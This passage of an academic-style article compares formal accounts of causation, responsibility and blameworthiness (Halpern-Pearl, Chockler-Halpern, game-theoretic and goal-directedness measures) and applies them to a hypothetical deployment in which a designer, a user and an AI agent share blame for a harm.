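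The second problem is deciding which policies to carry over into the imagined case. After a post-policy intervention, they all carry over. For pre-policy interventions, Hammond and colleagues describe two principles. The *simplicity principle* is to recompute every policy from scratch. The *closest possible world principle* is to keep every policy that the change could not have affected. They mostly use the simplicity principle, but acknowledge that it can discard evidence about what the players were doing.

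In a variant of the deployment example, the closest possible world principle and the simplicity principle can give different probabilities of harm. Suppose the guarded objective's penalty is 10, so that the AI agent takes care after "skip" but takes the shortcut after "keep", and suppose that keeping the check does not itself reduce the user's utility. The user in fact skipped the check, and harm followed. If the designer had chosen the guarded objective, the user would still skip the check under the closest possible world principle, because the designer's policy has no influence on the user's. The AI agent would then take care, and the probability of harm would be 0. The simplicity principle also allows an indifferent user to keep the check, in which case the AI agent would take the shortcut and the probability would be 0.25. The closest possible world principle seems better for attribution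 because it retains what the investigator knows about the user's actual choice.

With the original numbers, neither problem affects the designer's result, because under the guarded objective the AI agent always takes the careful route, which never leads to harm.

### Is the AI system a player at all?

All of this assumes that the AI agent belongs in the game as a player. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to check this by defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A company that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would charge something else if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not, since it would still sit there if the pipe were wider.

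The main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse does best to head right, but it would do better to head left if the ice made it slip more often than not, or if the cheese were usually on the left. If the mouse learns of such changes and adjusts, it passes the test.

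Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure for building the game from experiments:

1. Hold all variables constant except two, including the policies and tables. Vary one of the two and draw an arrow if the other responds.
2. For each arrow between two rules, find out whether it is *terminal*. The arrow is terminal if the second rule still responds to the first when the first rule's variable no longer affects anything else, and stops responding when the second rule's own variable no longer affects anything.
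3. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its rule, and a utility if one leaves it. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same player.

The terminal arrows distinguish what a player values for its own sake from what it values as a means. The mouse responds to a change in the ice only if its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so the procedure labels the cheese rather than the position as the mouse's utility.

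In the deployment example, the procedure identifies the designer, the user and the AI agent as players. The designer and the user each respond only to their own costs, but they count as players because they would choose differently if those costs were reversed. The AI agent counts because it would take the careful route if that route earned a higher reward. The procedure also shows how the AI agent's relation to harm depends on its objective. If shortcuts became harmless, an agent trained on the guarded objective would start taking them, since they would be worth 10 instead of −14. An agent trained only for speed takes shortcuts whether or not they cause harm, so its policy would not change.

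The procedure can also reveal that a diagram wrongly makes a system look safe. Under an earlier analysis, a content recommender counted as safe because its reward came from a model of the user's original opinions, which seemed to give it no incentive to change them. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a model is often built from data on past users' behavior. If people's opinions shifted differently, the data would change, which would change the model and then the recommender's policy. The original diagram omitted this chain of effects.

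An existing thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires its heater to cool, so under this test it is not an agent, although the thermostat together with its designers is. Kenton and colleagues likewise count a reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. The AI agent that adapts to the designer's objective is therefore the system plus its training, which the designer ran. This is awkward because the diagram shows the designer and the AI agent as clearly separate parties. One can still treat the AI system as a player to work out the designer's 0.8 without concluding that the released model deserves any blame.

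Released language models complicate this because one can tell them that the consequences have changed. Kenton and colleagues require only that the system receives this information in a form its policy can respond to, which is easy with humans because they understand language. A released model that changed its route when told that the shortcut had become dangerous would arguably pass the test that the thermostat fails. Whether it passes depends on the modeller, who could instead treat the message as another input to a fixed policy.

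Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct game under five assumptions. Among other things, players must respond optimally to every change, break ties consistently and have payoffs that their own decisions affect. When two players share a utility, as when a robot is built to have the same goals as its owner, the procedure merges them into one player. This seriously limits its use for attribution, because an investigator may need to distinguish a well-aligned assistant from its user. The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If a utility is missing, the procedure labels its causes as utilities. For a large model, each experiment on the effect of training could require another expensive training run.

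### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Real systems may pursue a goal only weakly, which a yes-or-no test can't capture. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead scores a system by how much better one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a mouse that heads towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

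The measure uses only behaviour in the situations that actually arise, which makes it risky for assigning responsibility. The speed-only agent always takes the shortcut, and the shortcut always makes harm more likely, so the hypothesis that the agent's goal is to cause harm predicts its behaviour perfectly. The agent scores the full 0.69 for that goal, although harm plays no part in its reward. Making the shortcut harmless would show the mistake, because the agent would still take it. MacDermott and colleagues recognise the general problem and suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might separate true goals from spurious ones.

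A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

They asked models to build towers from blocks whose heights the models could only measure with error, and separately tested the skills involved to estimate what each model could achieve. They tested the models in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1. Many took too few measurements when height estimation was only one part of a larger task, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only a little. Those models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But the method could be used to check an assumption behind the designer's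 0.8, that the AI agent fully uses its abilities to pursue whatever objective it has. More recent work, including *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), combines tests in altered environments with probes of a model's internal activity.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) sets a stricter standard for agency, tying it to a persistent internal state that the surroundings don't fully determine. The paper suggests that establishing agency in an engineered system may require learning through interaction with the physical world. Many language models would not meet this standard, which may affect whether they can deserve blame. But calculating the designer's difference requires knowing only whether the system's policy would have changed.

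Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anybody can measure goal-directedness objectively. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its behaviour may fit wanting that particular piece, wanting any cheese or just wanting to end its hunger. They also argue that once several parties influence one another, each has to reason about the others' reasoning, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This second objection is weak in the deployment example, where only the AI agent's policy depends on anyone else's, but it would be much stronger in a system of many AI agents that adapt to one another.

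In their view, a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. That is enough to decide whether to draw an AI system as a player, since the purpose is to predict how it would respond to a change. But the score alone can't show that a harm came from the system's own goals rather than its designer's choices, because a well-trained agent would score just as highly for an objective its designer gave it.

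## Testing whether a party's choice caused the harm

The figures so far measure how much each party could have changed the risk of harm. Once harm has occurred, an investigator also wants to know whether a given choice was an *actual cause*, meaning that it caused that particular harm. A choice can raise the risk without being an actual cause. For example, if two people separately sabotage a machine and the first fault destroys it before the second takes effect, both people raised the risk but only one caused the damage.

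Courts commonly use the *but-for test*, under which a choice caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test usually gives the right answer, but it fails when something else would have caused the same harm. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a well-known example of what philosophers call *pre-emption*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle instead, so her throw fails the but-for test even though her rock broke the bottle.

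In cases of pre-emption, the but-for test would clear some AI systems too easily. Suppose the shortcut always leads to harm, and a company keeps a second AI agent on standby that takes it whenever the first one doesn't. If the first agent takes the shortcut, it did not cause the harm under the but-for test, because the standby agent would otherwise have done the same damage. A company could therefore clear any agent by keeping a similar backup.

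### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl's remedy is to apply the but-for test while holding some of the facts fixed. They published one version in 2001 and an updated one in 2005, and Halpern's 2015 paper modifies it again. In the modified version, a choice or set of choices X is an actual cause of the harm if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X and the harm both happened.
- AC2: There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that changing X while holding those variables at their actual values would have prevented the harm.
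- AC3: No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire. AC2 is the main condition. When no variables are held fixed, it is the same as the but-for test, so any single choice that passes the but-for test is also an actual cause.

Applying the definition to Suzy and Billy requires a model with variables for both who throws and whose rock hits the bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

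Suzy's throw meets AC1 because she threw and the bottle shattered. It meets AC2 because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit and suppose that Suzy had not thrown, neither rock hits and the bottle survives. AC3 holds because the cause has only one part. Suzy's throw is therefore an actual cause. Billy's throw fails AC2 because, without it, Suzy's rock would still have hit and shattered the bottle, whichever actual facts we held fixed.

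The test now also counts the first AI agent's choice as a cause of the harm, even though a standby agent was available. The standby agent did nothing, and if we hold that fixed and switch the first agent to the careful route, the harm does not occur. Halpern applies the same reasoning to a version of the rock-throwing story in which Billy waits to see whether Suzy throws.

The two earlier versions let the analyst set other variables to values they did not actually have, with an extra clause to exclude choices like Billy's. This led to some odd results. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, the two B voters did not cause A's victory, but they did if the ballot also includes a third candidate, C, for whom nobody votes. The analyst can then suppose that eight of A's supporters switch to C, which leaves A ahead of C by 9 to 8, so a single B voter could create a tie by switching to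 C too. The modified version avoids this because it lets the analyst hold votes fixed only as people actually cast them. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that this one is useful.

### When either choice would have been enough

A variant of the deployment example shows *overdetermination*, where two or more choices were each enough to cause the harm. Suppose the AI agent takes the shortcut if the objective is speed-only or the user says to skip the check, and the shortcut always leads to harm. The designer chose speed-only and the user said to skip the check. The rule that determines the agent's route includes the effect of training, so changing the objective here means training a different agent.

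The agent would still have taken the shortcut if the designer had set a guarded objective or if the user had kept the check, because the other party's choice was enough to lead to it. Neither choice is therefore a but-for cause of the harm by itself. The agent's shortcut is a but-for cause, because the careful route would have prevented the harm. Applying the but-for test to one party at a time therefore places blame only on the AI agent, although the designer and the user had each done enough to produce its behaviour.

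Under the modified definition, the designer's and the user's choices together form a single cause, because changing both would have prevented the harm but changing only one would not, whatever else the analyst held fixed. Halpern calls each choice *part of a cause*. Under the two earlier versions, each choice is a cause by itself, because the analyst can set the instruction to "keep", and the harm then depends on the objective.

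Halpern counts it as an advantage that the modified version distinguishes this case from one where the agent takes the shortcut only if both the objective is speed-only and the user says to skip. In that second case, each choice is a but-for cause, and all versions agree. The distinction helps with attribution because either party alone could have prevented the harm in the second case but not in the first. Still, what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in Halpern's sense, so an investigator who looked only for complete single causes would miss both the designer and the user in the first case.

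The verdict also depends on what the model records. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match would each have started on its own, and the same argument applies here. Suppose the model records whether the shortcut came about through the objective alone, the instruction alone or both. In fact it was both. If we change the objective to guarded while holding fixed the fact that it was not the instruction alone, the shortcut cannot come about in any of the three ways, so the agent takes care. The objective is therefore a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning so is the instruction. But if the model records only whether the instruction acted alone, the objective is a cause and the instruction is not even part of one.

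Halpern regards this as a feature, because including a variable shows that the modeller cares about the mechanism it describes. In a dispute about blame it is closer to a weakness, since a user's lawyer could clear the user by choosing which variables to include. A sensible safeguard is to admit only variables that somebody could check. Film footage could show whose rock hit the bottle, but it may be much harder to establish whether one influence or two led a trained network to take a shortcut.

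### Degrees of responsibility

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how close each party came to making the difference. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of responsibility* of a cause as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the harm depends on that cause. A choice that is not a cause has degree 0. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner has degree 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five other people must switch before any one vote matters, so each vote has degree 1/6.

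In the overdetermined variant, changing the instruction is enough to make the harm depend on the objective, so the designer's k is 1 and the designer's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The user has the same values. The AI agent's k is 0 because the harm already depends on its route.

| Test | Designer | User | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for, one party at a time | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
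| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| Earlier Halpern-Pearl versions | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of a total. They also fall as more parties join in. If a manager's standing instruction and an employee's request would each have been enough to produce the shortcut, the designer's degree would drop to 1/3, even though the objective would be just as reckless. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that this conflicts with American tort law, under which a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

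They also propose giving variables different weights. If the designer's choice had three times the weight of the user's, their degrees of responsibility in the variant would be 3/4 and 1/4. But the causal model doesn't determine the weights, so the analyst would need a separate argument for them.

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility. They imagine a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have degree 0. Yet all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, which is the degree of responsibility each could expect before firing.

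### How likely is it that the harm depended on each choice?

All these tests assume that the analyst knows how the noise turned out. In the original deployment example, a shortcut after "skip" leads to harm only 80% of the time, and nobody observes what determines whether it does. The analyst can still calculate the *probability of necessity*, which is the probability that a different choice would have prevented the harm, given the actual choices and that harm occurred.

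For the AI agent, this probability is 1 because the careful route never leads to harm. For the designer, it is 1 if the agent adapts to a guarded objective and 0 if the agent's policy stays fixed. The first case is more relevant because the designer's real alternative was to train a different agent.

Of every 100 shortcuts, 80 lead to harm without the check and 20 lead to harm with it. The user's figure depends on how many shortcuts are in both groups.

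| Noise behind the harm | Harm either way | Harm only if skipped | Harm only if kept | No harm either way | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared threshold | 20 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| Independent for each instruction | 16 | 64 | 4 | 16 | 64/80 = 0.8 |
| No overlap | 0 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80/80 = 1 |

In the first row, a single random number between 0 and 1 represents how robust the situation is. Harm follows if the number is below 0.8 without the check or below 0.2 with it. Every case that goes wrong with the check would also have gone wrong without it, which is the assumption behind the earlier counterfactual figure of 0.25. In the second row, each instruction has its own random draw. Between 0 and 20 cases can go wrong both with and without the check, so the probability of necessity must lie between 0.75 and 1.

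As with models A and B, observed probabilities can't narrow this range, so the investigator needs to know something about how the check works. A check that only catches faults fits the first row. The second row implies that the check causes harm in 4 cases out of 100, which is possible if running it sometimes restarts a fragile service. For the third row, the check would have to cause harm in every case where skipping it was safe, which is hard to believe. The best estimate for most safety checks is therefore 0.75. Although this is the lowest figure in the range, it still means that the user's instruction more likely than not caused the harm.

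In other cases, the verdict can depend on how the model treats noise. Chockler and Halpern discuss Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbour Glenn's probability of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Glenn catches a cold, which costs $300. In their model, people differ in how immune they are, which works like a threshold that stays the same whether or not Joe sprays. The spraying therefore made the difference with probability (30 − 20)/30 = 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. They mention that other causal models could fit the story. If the noise were independent between the two scenarios, the same statistics would give a probability of 0.8 and damages of $240. A court that required causation to be more likely than not would reject Glenn's claim under the first model and accept it under the second.

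### Responsibility as the power to prevent harm

Another tradition starts from what the parties could have prevented. Baier, Funke and Majumdar, in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, model the situation as a game tree and define three ways in which a group of players can be responsible for an event:

- *Forward*: the group had a strategy that would have ruled out the event whatever the other players did.
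- *Strategic backward*: at some point in the actual course of play, the group could have ruled out the event, given what it knew at the time.
- *Causal backward*: the group could have avoided the event if the other players' strategies and the outcomes of chance had stayed the same.

Only the smallest such groups count, so nobody becomes responsible just by being grouped with someone who is. Baier and colleagues prove that the causal version matches the but-for test, applied to groups as well as individuals. The strategic version also takes into account what each party knows. Suppose four bystanders arrive one after another at an accident with three victims, and each can save one. The first and third help, the second and fourth do not, and a victim dies. Only the fourth bystander is strategically responsible, because only the fourth could be certain that helping would save the last victim.

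In the original deployment example, the strategic version places all the responsibility on one party. If the AI agent chooses freely, it is the responsible party, because it moves last and can rule out harm by taking the careful route. The designer and the user can't rule out harm even together, because the agent might still take the shortcut, which carries a risk of 0.2. If the analyst instead treats the agent's behaviour as a product of training, the designer can rule out harm by choosing the guarded objective and so has all the responsibility. The strategic version is a poor guide to harms that depend on chance, because it counts only the ability to rule out harm. The user has no responsibility in either model, even though skipping the check raised the risk from 0.2 to 0.8.

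Baier and colleagues also divide responsibility numerically, using the Shapley value. This is a player's average contribution over all the orders in which the group could form. In the overdetermined variant, their causal version gives the AI agent 2/3 and the designer and the user 1/6 each. These values are shares of a total, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility.

### Is Billy responsible too?

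Baier and colleagues reject the Halpern-Pearl definition's verdict on Suzy and Billy. To single out Suzy, the definition holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, but nobody decided that it would not hit. They think we should compare what the players did only with other things the players could have done, and on that comparison Suzy and Billy are equally responsible. In their example, two assassins shoot the same person simultaneously, neither knowing about the other. Physics may determine which bullet arrives first, but we would hold both assassins responsible.

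Earlier Halpern-Pearl work already addresses this by separating causation from blame. The assassin whose bullet arrived second did not cause the death, but had every reason to expect the shot to kill and so deserves blame. Halpern makes a similar point about two companies that dump 100 kg and 60 kg of pollutant into a river, where 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only the first company is a cause, but the second can still deserve some blame if it didn't know how much the first would dump. Criminal law often distinguishes murder from attempted murder in a similar way.

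This reply seems to deal with the assassins. Asking whose rock broke the bottle is reasonable, though, and an account that doesn't distinguish Suzy from Billy can't answer it. The objection is stronger against deriving responsibility directly from causation, as the degree of responsibility does. In the detailed model of the rocks, Suzy's degree is 1 and Billy's is 0, yet Chockler and Halpern concede that a court would probably hold Billy partly responsible. They also question whether to consider a situation in which a perfectly aimed rock misses an intact bottle. If the analyst disallows that situation, Suzy's degree falls to 1/2.

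A second example is harder for the Halpern-Pearl definition. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. The bodyguard's friend, an assassin, then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there and the rescue will make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. Every version of the definition makes the antidote a cause of the survival, because removing it while holding the poison fixed would be fatal. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison. By the same logic, a safety filter could count as stopping attacks that its vendor sent only because the filter was on.

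Baier and colleagues hold that no individual is causally responsible for the survival. Halpern agrees that calling the antidote a cause seems unreasonable, and handles the case by adding a rule that the analyst should ignore imagined situations much less normal than what happened, such as the assassin adding the poison anyway. The rule works here, but it gives the analyst another judgement to defend. Blame can be measured without settling this dispute, because, as Halpern points out, one could substitute another counterfactual definition of causation without changing the formal definitions of blameworthiness and intention.

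### Where the two accounts agree

The causal and strategic accounts overlap, despite the dispute between them. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) gives a method for turning a causal model into a game. Players act in the order that their variables influence one another, and anyone outside the group being examined follows the causal model. Kerkhove and colleagues show that a group's choices are a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it.

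One example is a semi-autonomous car with a distracted driver and an obstacle ahead. The detection system signals the obstacle, the driving assistant brakes, and there is no collision. This signal is a but-for cause of the safe outcome. In the game, this means the detection system could have caused a collision by not signaling, because the assistant would not have braked and the driver was not paying attention.

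For causes that fail the but-for test, the match holds only in an altered game, where the facts used in AC2 are fixed in advance. For example, Suzy had a strategy to save the bottle in a game where Billy's rock can't hit it. Baier and colleagues reject this comparison, so the theorem shows where the two sides disagree but not who is right. If the fixed facts are players' choices, the original game is enough, but the group must include those players. The AI agent with a spare could not have prevented the harm alone, but it could have done so together with the standby agent.

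The equivalence holds only for minimal groups, a restriction that the published proof does not check. A group that has a strategy keeps it when an uninvolved player joins, but AC3 excludes that player from the cause. The analyst must also already know which facts to hold fixed, a limitation that Kerkhove and colleagues acknowledge. The method can therefore find but-for causes but not, in general, other causes.

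It also requires a model without randomness, so for the deployment example one would have to apply it separately to each of the four kinds of case in the table of 100 shortcuts and then weight the results. The model also can't contain a loop through which a variable influences itself. *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kerkhove, 2025) points out that this rules out players whose policies depend on one another, as the worker's and the firm's do in the job market example.

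### Requiring both a contribution and an alternative

One could also require that a responsible party both contributed to the harm and could have avoided it. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance define responsibility this way in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, for games in which everyone moves at once in each round. They find the causal contributions by replacing as many moves as possible with waiting and keeping only the minimal chains of moves that still produce the outcome. If Suzy's rocks have already broken the bottle, Billy's later throw belongs to no chain. If both throws arrive together and either would have been enough, Suzy and Billy each have a separate chain, so each is causally responsible. This result resembles that of the earlier Halpern-Pearl versions.

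The main example is an attempted murder. Two killers each put half a lethal dose in a drink, and a waiter serves it. A guard could intervene but does nothing. If the waiter had not served the drink, one of the killers would have done so in the next round.

| Party | Contributed causally | Could have prevented it, given the others' strategies | Combined responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
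| Waiter | Yes | No | No |
| Guard | No | Yes | No |

The guard's row follows from a rule that doing nothing is never an actual cause. The Halpern-Pearl definition has no such rule, and would make the guard's inaction a but-for cause because intervening would have stopped the attempt. This matters for designers, whose failures are often omissions. Under the rule, a designer who leaves out a safeguard, like the guard, would have no combined responsibility, however easy the safeguard was to add. The result could also depend on wording, because "skip the check" is an act if the user types it and an omission if the user leaves a setting alone.

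The method seems right to clear the waiter, but it does so for the wrong reason. Karimian and colleagues leave knowledge and intention for future work, so her ignorance of the poison doesn't affect the result. She is cleared only because a killer was ready to serve the drink if she didn't. Without that backup plan, she would have combined responsibility for the attempt, even though she would know no more about the poison. With the backup plan, the method would also clear a waiter who knew about the poison.

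## Scoring how blameworthy each party is

A waiter who unknowingly serves a poisoned drink deserves no blame, and one who serves it because the killers would shoot him for refusing deserves very little. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *degree of blameworthiness* allows for both excuses. It compares what a party did with an available alternative, using only what one could expect beforehand, so the score doesn't depend on whether harm follows.

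### How the score works

For a single alternative, the score is

(rise in the probability of the harm) × (S − extra cost of the alternative) / S

The rise is the probability of harm under the actual action minus the probability under the alternative. If that difference is negative, the rise counts as 0. The extra cost also counts as 0 if the alternative has a lower cost than the actual action. S is the *cost-sensitivity*, a number chosen by the analyst that must exceed the cost of every available action. The name is a little misleading, because a larger S makes cost matter less. As S grows, the fraction approaches 1 and only the probabilities matter.

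Bob can save Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom is certain to die if Bob does nothing and certain to live if Bob sacrifices himself, so Bob's inaction raises the probability of Tom's death by 1, the highest possible rise. Suppose losing his life costs Bob 100. With S = 101, his score is 1 × (101 − 100)/101, or about 0.01. With S = 1,000, it is 0.9. Most people wouldn't blame Bob, so an analyst who shares their view has to choose an S close to the cost of a life. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that this choice is somewhat subjective and expect it to vary with the situation.

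When a party has several alternatives, its overall score is the highest score for any one of them. If Bob could also have saved Tom by throwing him a rope, at a cost of 1, his score with S = 101 would be 100/101, or about 0.99. He would not be excused just because another way of saving Tom would have killed him.

The score applies to one outcome at a time, so a high score doesn't mean the action was wrong overall. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die if a bystander does nothing. If the bystander pulls a lever, five of them still die, but the sixth dies only with probability 0.2. A bystander who does nothing has a score of 0 for those five deaths and, if pulling the lever has no downside, 0.8 for the sixth. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one is fully blameworthy for that one death, although most people think the choice was reasonable.

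### The version for games

Hammond and colleagues adapt the formula to structural causal games. They calculate the probabilities with the players' policies in place, and they treat the cost of an alternative as all the expected utility a player would lose by choosing it.

Hammond and colleagues use an example with two robots in a warehouse. Robot one fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly. If it moves quickly, it breaks something with probability 1/3. Robot two sees how robot one moves and decides whether to patrol. Patrolling lets it repair breakages but obstructs robot one with probability 1/2. Robot one gets 5 for a quick order and 2 for a slow one, loses 3 for a breakage, and gets nothing if obstructed. In the equilibrium they examine, robot one moves quickly, and robot two patrols only if it sees robot one move quickly.

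Robot one's score for the breakage depends on how moving quickly compares with moving slowly. Moving quickly raises the probability of a breakage from 0 to 1/3. It is worth 5 − 3 × 1/3 = 4 without obstruction, and so 2 on average when robot two patrols. Moving slowly is also worth 2, because robot two then stays out of the way. Robot one would have lost nothing by moving slowly, so its score is 1/3 for every value of S.

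This score depends on the other robot's policy. If robot two never patrolled, moving quickly would be worth 4, and robot one would lose 2 by slowing down. With S = 10, robot one's score would fall to 1/3 × 8/10, or about 0.27, even though it would be exactly as likely to break something. Under the formula, having more to gain from speed gives robot one a better excuse.

Counting every loss of utility as a cost also differs from the original definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count only an action's effects on variables the modeller has picked to represent things like difficulty, danger and emotional strain. The broader definition has an advantage in the trolley case. If the bystander loses 1 for each death, they would lose 4 more by leaving the lever alone than by pulling it, and with S = 10 the score for the one death falls from 1 to 0.6.

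The broader definition wrongly scores a malicious user as less blameworthy than one who skips the check out of laziness. Suppose the user in the deployment example wants the harm and gains 5 if it happens. Skipping the check is then worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the user, while keeping it is worth 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 0. The cost of keeping the check rises from 1 to 4, so with S = 10 the user's score drops from 0.54 to 0.36. The original definition avoids this as long as the modeller doesn't count the lost enjoyment of the harm as a cost, and an analyst who uses the version for games should leave it out too.

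### Scores for the deployment example

Hammond and colleagues' formula keeps all policies fixed while one decision changes. Applied literally, it gives the designer a score of 0, because changing the objective can't affect an AI agent whose policy is already fixed. In the scores below, the AI agent therefore adapts its policy to the objective.

| Party | Alternative | Rise in probability of harm | Extra cost | Score with S = 10 | Score with S = 5 |
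|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Guarded objective | 0.8 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| User | Keep the check | 0.6 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| AI agent | Careful route | 0.8 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

For example, the designer's score with S = 10 is 0.8 × (10 − 3)/10 = 0.56. The user's rise of 0.6 is lower than the 0.75 probability of necessity because the rise is a forecast, while the probability of necessity is calculated given that harm occurred.

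If cost is ignored, the designer and the AI agent tie at 0.8 and the user has the lowest score. With S = 10, the designer is slightly ahead of the user and the AI agent comes last. With S = 5, the user is clearly the most blameworthy, since keeping the check would have cost little. The user's score passes the AI agent's when S falls below 13 and the designer's when S falls below 9. When cost is counted, the designer always scores higher than the AI agent, because their choices raised the risk by the same amount and the designer's alternative cost less.

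The ranking of the designer and the user therefore depends on S, which the facts don't determine. An analyst could at least report the values of S at which the order changes, and ask whether anyone in the dispute would defend a value that reverses the ranking. Reporting only the scores for S = 10, where the first two parties differ by 0.02, would be much less honest.

Like Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, the scores don't need to add up to 1. They sum to 2.2 without costs, 1.58 with S = 10 and 0.96 with S = 5. Dividing compensation between the parties would require a different rule, such as the Shapley value.

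Taking the maximum over alternatives can matter here as well. Suppose the designer could also have added a warning to the AI agent's instructions, which would have halved the risk at a cost of 0.5. The rise in risk relative to this option is only 0.4. With S = 10, the warning gives a score of 0.38, so the designer's overall score stays at 0.56. With S = 5, the warning gives 0.36 and the guarded objective gives 0.32, so the overall score rises to 0.36. The designer is then blamed mainly for leaving out the warning, because the higher cost of the guarded objective is a better excuse when S is smaller.

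### Should lost reward excuse an AI agent?

The AI agent has the lowest score in the last two columns because the careful route would have earned it 4 fewer points of reward than the shortcut. But the designer decided how much reward each route would earn. If the designer raises the reward for the shortcut from 10 to 12, the difference grows to 6 points, and the AI agent's score with S = 10 falls from 0.48 to 0.32. The designer's score stays at 0.56. A designer can thus reduce the AI agent's blame by raising the reward for the shortcut, without anyone else's blame increasing.

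The size of the reward is also arbitrary. If the designer halves all of the AI agent's rewards and penalties, the ranking of the routes doesn't change, so the agent behaves exactly as before. But the agent now gives up 2 units of reward by taking the careful route, and its score rises to 0.64, the highest of the three. If the designer doubles the rewards and penalties instead, the score falls to 0.16. Money might provide a common scale for the designer and the user, but it is hard to see what could do so for a training reward.

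People don't usually excuse someone for causing harm because avoiding it would have meant giving up a gain. A hired killer is no less to blame because the fee was higher, though someone who kills under threat of death might be. The formula can't distinguish the fee from the threat, since both enter it as differences in utility. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives as examples of cost mental effort, time, emotional strain and harmful consequences such as death. These are burdens on the person who acts, and giving up a gain is not obviously one of them.

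The size of the reward gap doesn't measure how hard it would be for the AI agent to resist the shortcut, because an agent that always picks the better option takes the shortcut whether it is better by 6 points or by 0.1. A better argument for considering the gap is that losing reward might be bad for the system itself. That would require evidence that the system has interests, and a utility function that merely predicts its behaviour doesn't provide any.

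It therefore seems best not to count lost reward as an excuse, but to count losses to other people. Suppose the careful route would have delayed the user's work, and the user would have put this loss at 1. The AI agent then had a reason to avoid that route which a conscientious human assistant might also have had, and its score with S = 10 would be 0.8 × 9/10 = 0.72.

This puts the AI agent at the top of the ranking, but only because it could have prevented much of the risk while giving up little. That may seem harsh on a system that did what its designer trained it to do, and whether it is fair to blame the agent also depends on what it knew.

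### Whose beliefs count?

The probabilities in the formula come from an *epistemic state*, a set of causal models, each with a probability. The obvious choice is the party's own beliefs. A user who is 90% sure that the designer trained the AI agent to take care will think that skipping the check adds only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 to the risk. With S = 10, this user's score is about 0.05, compared with 0.54 for a user who knows about the shortcut.

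Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give two examples where they would judge someone by the beliefs that person should have had rather than by their actual beliefs. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely believe that driving is safe. A doctor may sincerely believe that a drug is harmless, having been too lazy to read the leaflet that warns against giving it to patients with a certain heart condition. The formula accepts any epistemic state, and Friedenberg and Halpern suggest that it could be society's view of what a reasonable person would believe.

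The user in the deployment example may resemble the doctor. If the documentation stated clearly that the AI agent was trained only for speed, the user's score should be 0.54 even if the user never read it. If the designer advertised the system as cautious, a reasonable user would have believed it, and 0.05 is the fairer score. Evidence of what the designer told users can help settle which score applies.

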